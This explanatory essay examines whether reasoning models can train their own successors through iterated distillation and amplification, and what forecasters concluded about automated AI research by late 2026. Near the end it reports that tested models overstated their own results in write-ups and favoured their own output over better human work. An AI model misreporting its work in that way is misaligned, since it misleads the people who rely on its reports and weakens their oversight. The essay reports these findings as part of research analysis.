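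The example is also less of an exception than it first appears. Microsoft AI lists "self distillation" among the techniques that kept its reinforcement learning improving over thousands of steps, so it had no objection to a model learning from its own output. MAI-Thinking-1 was also the first model the company built with this process, so it had no predecessor in the series to learn from. Whether its successor also starts from scratch will be a better test.

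Developers had not agreed by 2026 on whether to use synthetic data. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Singh favoured it but presented the question as unsettled, citing MAI-Thinking-1 as a model trained without it.

### The Claude 3.5 Opus rumour

Anthropic had announced a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but never released it, and some people concluded that it had failed. Gwern wrote in the same comment that Anthropic had apparently chosen to keep the model private and distil it into the smaller Claude Sonnet, which would explain why Sonnet was so good for its price.

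The research firm SemiAnalysis had published much the same story in December 2024. It said that Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic used it to generate synthetic data and judge outputs during Sonnet's training. SemiAnalysis argued that it made little economic sense to sell the expensive model when the company could use it to improve the cheap one, which is very close to Gwern's reasoning about o1-pro.

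Amodei denied the story in his essay on DeepSeek on 29 January 2025, writing that Anthropic had not built Claude Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Willison had not seen this information anywhere before. In *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, The Decoder interpreted the denial as covering synthetic data from unreleased models such as Opus 3.5.

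However, Anthropic gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two models. It released the first in June 2024 and a considerably improved version in October, which many users called 3.6 to avoid confusion. Gwern's claim was about the October version. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his essay, between late January and late April 2024, and was released 15 months after GPT-4, in June. Both dates fit the first version, and the essay does not mention the second.

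Amodei may have meant both the June and October versions of Sonnet. "In any way" is a broad phrase, and the rumour was about how Sonnet had improved. He also wrote that Sonnet was still ahead of DeepSeek's model, by which he probably meant the version then on sale. But if Anthropic made the October version by training the June one further, it could have added data from Opus after the period Amodei gave for the training. His denial rules out the rumour for the June version but leaves it open for the October one. There is still no good public evidence that the rumour is true.

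Even if it is, it would not be an example of bootstrapping, because a smaller model would have been trained on a larger model's data, as the Qwen models were trained on R1's. Also, neither Claude model was a reasoning model like o1. The case would mainly support Gwern's suspicion that companies keep their best models to themselves.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

If a model is worth more as a source of training data than as a product, outsiders may never get to use it. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a similar concern about hidden progress.

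So far, OpenAI has not behaved this way with the models in Gwern's example. It released o3, the teacher, to the public in April 2025, months before it launched GPT-5, the student. It then offered GPT-5 even to free users and moved them to GPT-5 mini when they reached their limit. The launch presenters said this smaller model was better than o3 in many respects. That fits Gwern's expectation that strong performance would soon become cheap, though the presenters did not say that distillation was the reason.

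DeepSeek released both R1-Zero and R1. Dev2, the intermediate version that generated most of R1's training data, never became a product. Gwern was right about intermediate models in that limited sense, but Dev2 was not much of a secret, because DeepSeek published its scores and explained its purpose.

Gwern's explanation requires a company to hold a model back because the computation is more valuable for training a successor. The existence of an unreleased model is not enough to confirm this, since every company has unreleased models at any given moment, if only because it tests them before release. In January 2025, Amodei gave more mundane reasons why companies had not released larger models they had trained: some were "not yet ready", and others had needed more than one try to get right.

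## How far the loop can run, and what forecasters made of it

Gwern suggested that OpenAI's staff expected o4 or o5 to automate AI research. The argument from the loop to that expectation is fairly short, but each step depends on a premise that could be false.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| Each round produces a better model. | Search still finds right answers that the model would not give immediately, and a verifier can recognise them. |
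| A round takes less time than a new pre-training run. | The company can improve on its current model without waiting for a much larger one. |
| The gains compound. | A better model makes the next round about as productive as the last, although the remaining problems are harder. |
| A model that is good enough at code and mathematics automates AI research. | Skill at problems with checkable answers transfers to research, or research consists mostly of such problems. |

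Compounding is easy to take for granted. Suppose the first round brings one unit of progress and each later round brings r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total never reaches 2, however many rounds the company runs. If r is 0.9, it never reaches 10. Progress continues without limit only if r is at least 1. A single impressive round, such as the one from o1 to o3, is compatible with any of these values.

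### First reactions

Forecasts hardly moved at first. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the post Gwern was answering, Kidd wrote that AGI might be a year closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a strong form of AGI moved a year earlier, to mid-2031, when OpenAI announced o3, but it had varied between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. On the prediction market Manifold, it moved from 2030 to 2029. Kidd thought forecasters might already have allowed for something like o1, since chains of reasoning were not new. These figures predate Gwern's comment, so they reflect o3's scores, not the idea that o3 could train its successors.

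Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong contributor, replied to Gwern that public reproductions of o1's method had shown only one round of improvement. Because every model in DeepSeek's pipeline started from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1 shows only one round, which is not enough to determine r.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described much the same loop in early 2025 without naming Gwern, and called it a "potential flywheel". He thought distillation would speed it up, because small models can produce the next batch of data with less compute. Todd thought such models would be unusually well suited to AI research, which happens entirely on computers, has measurable results and depends heavily on software engineering. He also thought it quite likely that models would answer research-level questions in mathematics within two years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis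 that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 supports this prediction.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the possibility more systematically in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). He mentioned suggestions that OpenAI had trained o3 on many runs of o1, but he took the method from AlphaGo Zero, and noted that Anthony and colleagues and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had independently discovered it in 2017. Ord calls it iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification means improving a model's answers through search.

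Ord considered two ways a company could train on a reasoning model's output. It could add the model's best solutions to the data for pre-training a new base model, which would mainly let the older kind of scaling resume. Or it could amplify and distil many times in succession, with each round perhaps much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. He thought this second use might produce explosive growth. A process with a ceiling can still improve a great deal before reaching it. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it levelled off only after 40 days, far above any human player.

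However, Ord thought it "not at all clear" that the same would happen with language models. The process might level off early, or each distillation might need a much larger network than the last. The rounds might be too slow or too numerous, or the engineering might take years.

Ord was also concerned that a rapid ascent could go unnoticed. The EU's AI Act counts the computation a company spends on search during training, but by Ord's account it requires oversight only when the company deploys the model. Politicians and the public would therefore have no chance to try the best models and adjust to them before their eventual release, which would come as more of a shock. Ord wanted rules that make companies disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans for greater ones.

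*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, includes iterated distillation and amplification. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses the method in early 2027 to train a superhuman programmer. By then the company's models can also judge work that has no definite right answer, so it can use the method well beyond mathematics and code.

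The scenario thus assumes that someone has solved the verifier problem, which was one of Gwern's reasons for expecting a plateau. Gwern attributed to OpenAI the belief that the loop would produce a model that can automate research, whereas in *AI 2027* thousands of automated researchers are already at work and help make the loop effective. A reader could therefore accept most of the scenario and still doubt that the loop would have become effective by itself.

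### Transfer

The main reason to doubt the last step of the argument is Aidan McLaughlin's point, from November 2024, that most domains lack the clear, frequent rewards that suit reinforcement learning. If McLaughlin is right, the loop could make a model superb at competition problems but leave it mediocre at work whose quality is a matter of judgement. One of Todd's readers, who worked on climate prediction, made a similar objection from experience. In that field, it takes a long time to find out whether a method works, and experts disagree about which methods to use.

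Better evidence was available by late 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects rarely have an answer key, so this increase is good evidence that reasoning models improve at more than mathematics and code.

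But the increase may have come from companies training their models on work that resembles the freelance projects, rather than from transfer in the strict sense. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new domains. Such training would support the argument about timelines almost as well as transfer, provided that companies can keep creating tasks and verifiers for each new kind of work. It would be slower and more expensive than a loop that generalises by itself, though, and people might have to write many of the tasks.

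Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much less flattering result with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), its staff gave six recent models tasks from their jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

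On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a particular problem for the loop because the verifier will often have to be another model when there is no answer key. A model that favours its own kind of output would select the wrong transcripts.

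The two results are compatible, because a freelance brief usually specifies what the client wants, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out. AI research includes both kinds of work. The freelance results make it more plausible that models can take over the engineering, but it still looks doubtful that they can go on to automate research as a whole.

### Computation

Gwern expected computing power to decide who could run the loop. After OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project became public in January 2025, with talk of spending up to $500 billion, Gwern added to the comment that DeepSeek's lack of capital might matter even more once progress depended on search.

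Reasoning training had started from a very low base, so companies could expand it quickly for a while. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long that could last. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train o3 as o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning stage, and released it four months later. DeepSeek-R1, which was comparable to o1, had used roughly 6 × 10²³ operations on reasoning training, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶. Suppose reasoning training grows tenfold every four months and the largest runs grow fourfold a year. They meet after t months, where

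6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

This gives a t of about 11, in line with Epoch AI's own "perhaps within a year". The starting point is uncertain, though. Guo and colleagues put R1's cost at less than a third of the $1 million behind Epoch AI's figure, and using their estimate would add about three months. After the two meet, reasoning training can grow only as fast as training in general, and Epoch AI thought progress might slow too. It also warned that companies could run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips.

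The estimate was roughly right about computation. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

The expected slowdown in progress did not happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the estimate and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

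A more pessimistic analysis came from Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025. Ord compared the two curves that OpenAI had released for o1. Spending 100 times as much on search raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but spending 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep. Because both use a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases, so that

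k times more search ≈ k² times more reinforcement learning

Matching a hundredfold increase in search therefore takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3, with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. This fits the square-root rule, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

Companies could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning was cheap. In Ord's example, when it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training cost. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, and expected only another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out.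 Companies would then have to rely on longer reasoning, and pay for it every time someone used the model.

One reply to Ord repeated Gwern's point about o1 that if successful transcripts train the next model, part of what a company spends on search becomes an investment in training. Epoch AI also mentioned distillation when it argued that the burden would be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Better algorithms and hardware also lower such costs, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from distillation. Epoch AI added that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

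The reply addresses only part of Ord's argument, which is about the poor returns on reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on an existing ability very cheaply, as it did from DeepSeek's Dev2 to Dev3, but Dev3 was only slightly better than Dev2. To go much further, a company still has to pay for more search and reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's other objection is more damaging. Ord estimated his slopes from a few data points on OpenAI's early models, built when the company had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient. In a separate study at much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. If frontier companies have found an improvement of that size, Ord's factor of 10,000 falls to about 100. That possibility and the faster progress at Anthropic make the limit he described look much less firm than it did in 2025.

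### Forecasts in late 2026

The main evidence behind the newest forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staffing, computation and the performance of its models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

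Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Ord had worried about this kind of hidden progress, although the loop need not be its cause.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

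*AI 2027* had treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its authors' median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But by November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

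They do not list the loop among their reasons. Besides METR's report, they extrapolate how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work, what share of research tasks it has automated, and how good its "research taste" is (roughly, its judgement about which experiments to run). The group's August forecast, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was based on similar evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the programming tasks models can complete.

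The feedback loop in these forecasts differs from the one Gwern describes, in which a model contributes its transcripts as training data. In the forecasts, AI helps people find better methods, and those methods produce better AI. Both loops can operate together, and some of the progress that METR measured may have come from training on transcripts. Outsiders can't tell how much because so much of the evidence is redacted.

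Others made similar but more cautious forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Todd, who wrote about the flywheel in 2025, has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and finds it plausible that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

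Most of this evidence concerns AI that works alongside human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested something closer to replacing them by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated both results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

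The models seem to have lacked good ideas about what to try, and it is not obvious that training on more transcripts of solved problems would supply them. A poor verifier was not the problem, because anyone can measure whether a new training method works better than an old one.
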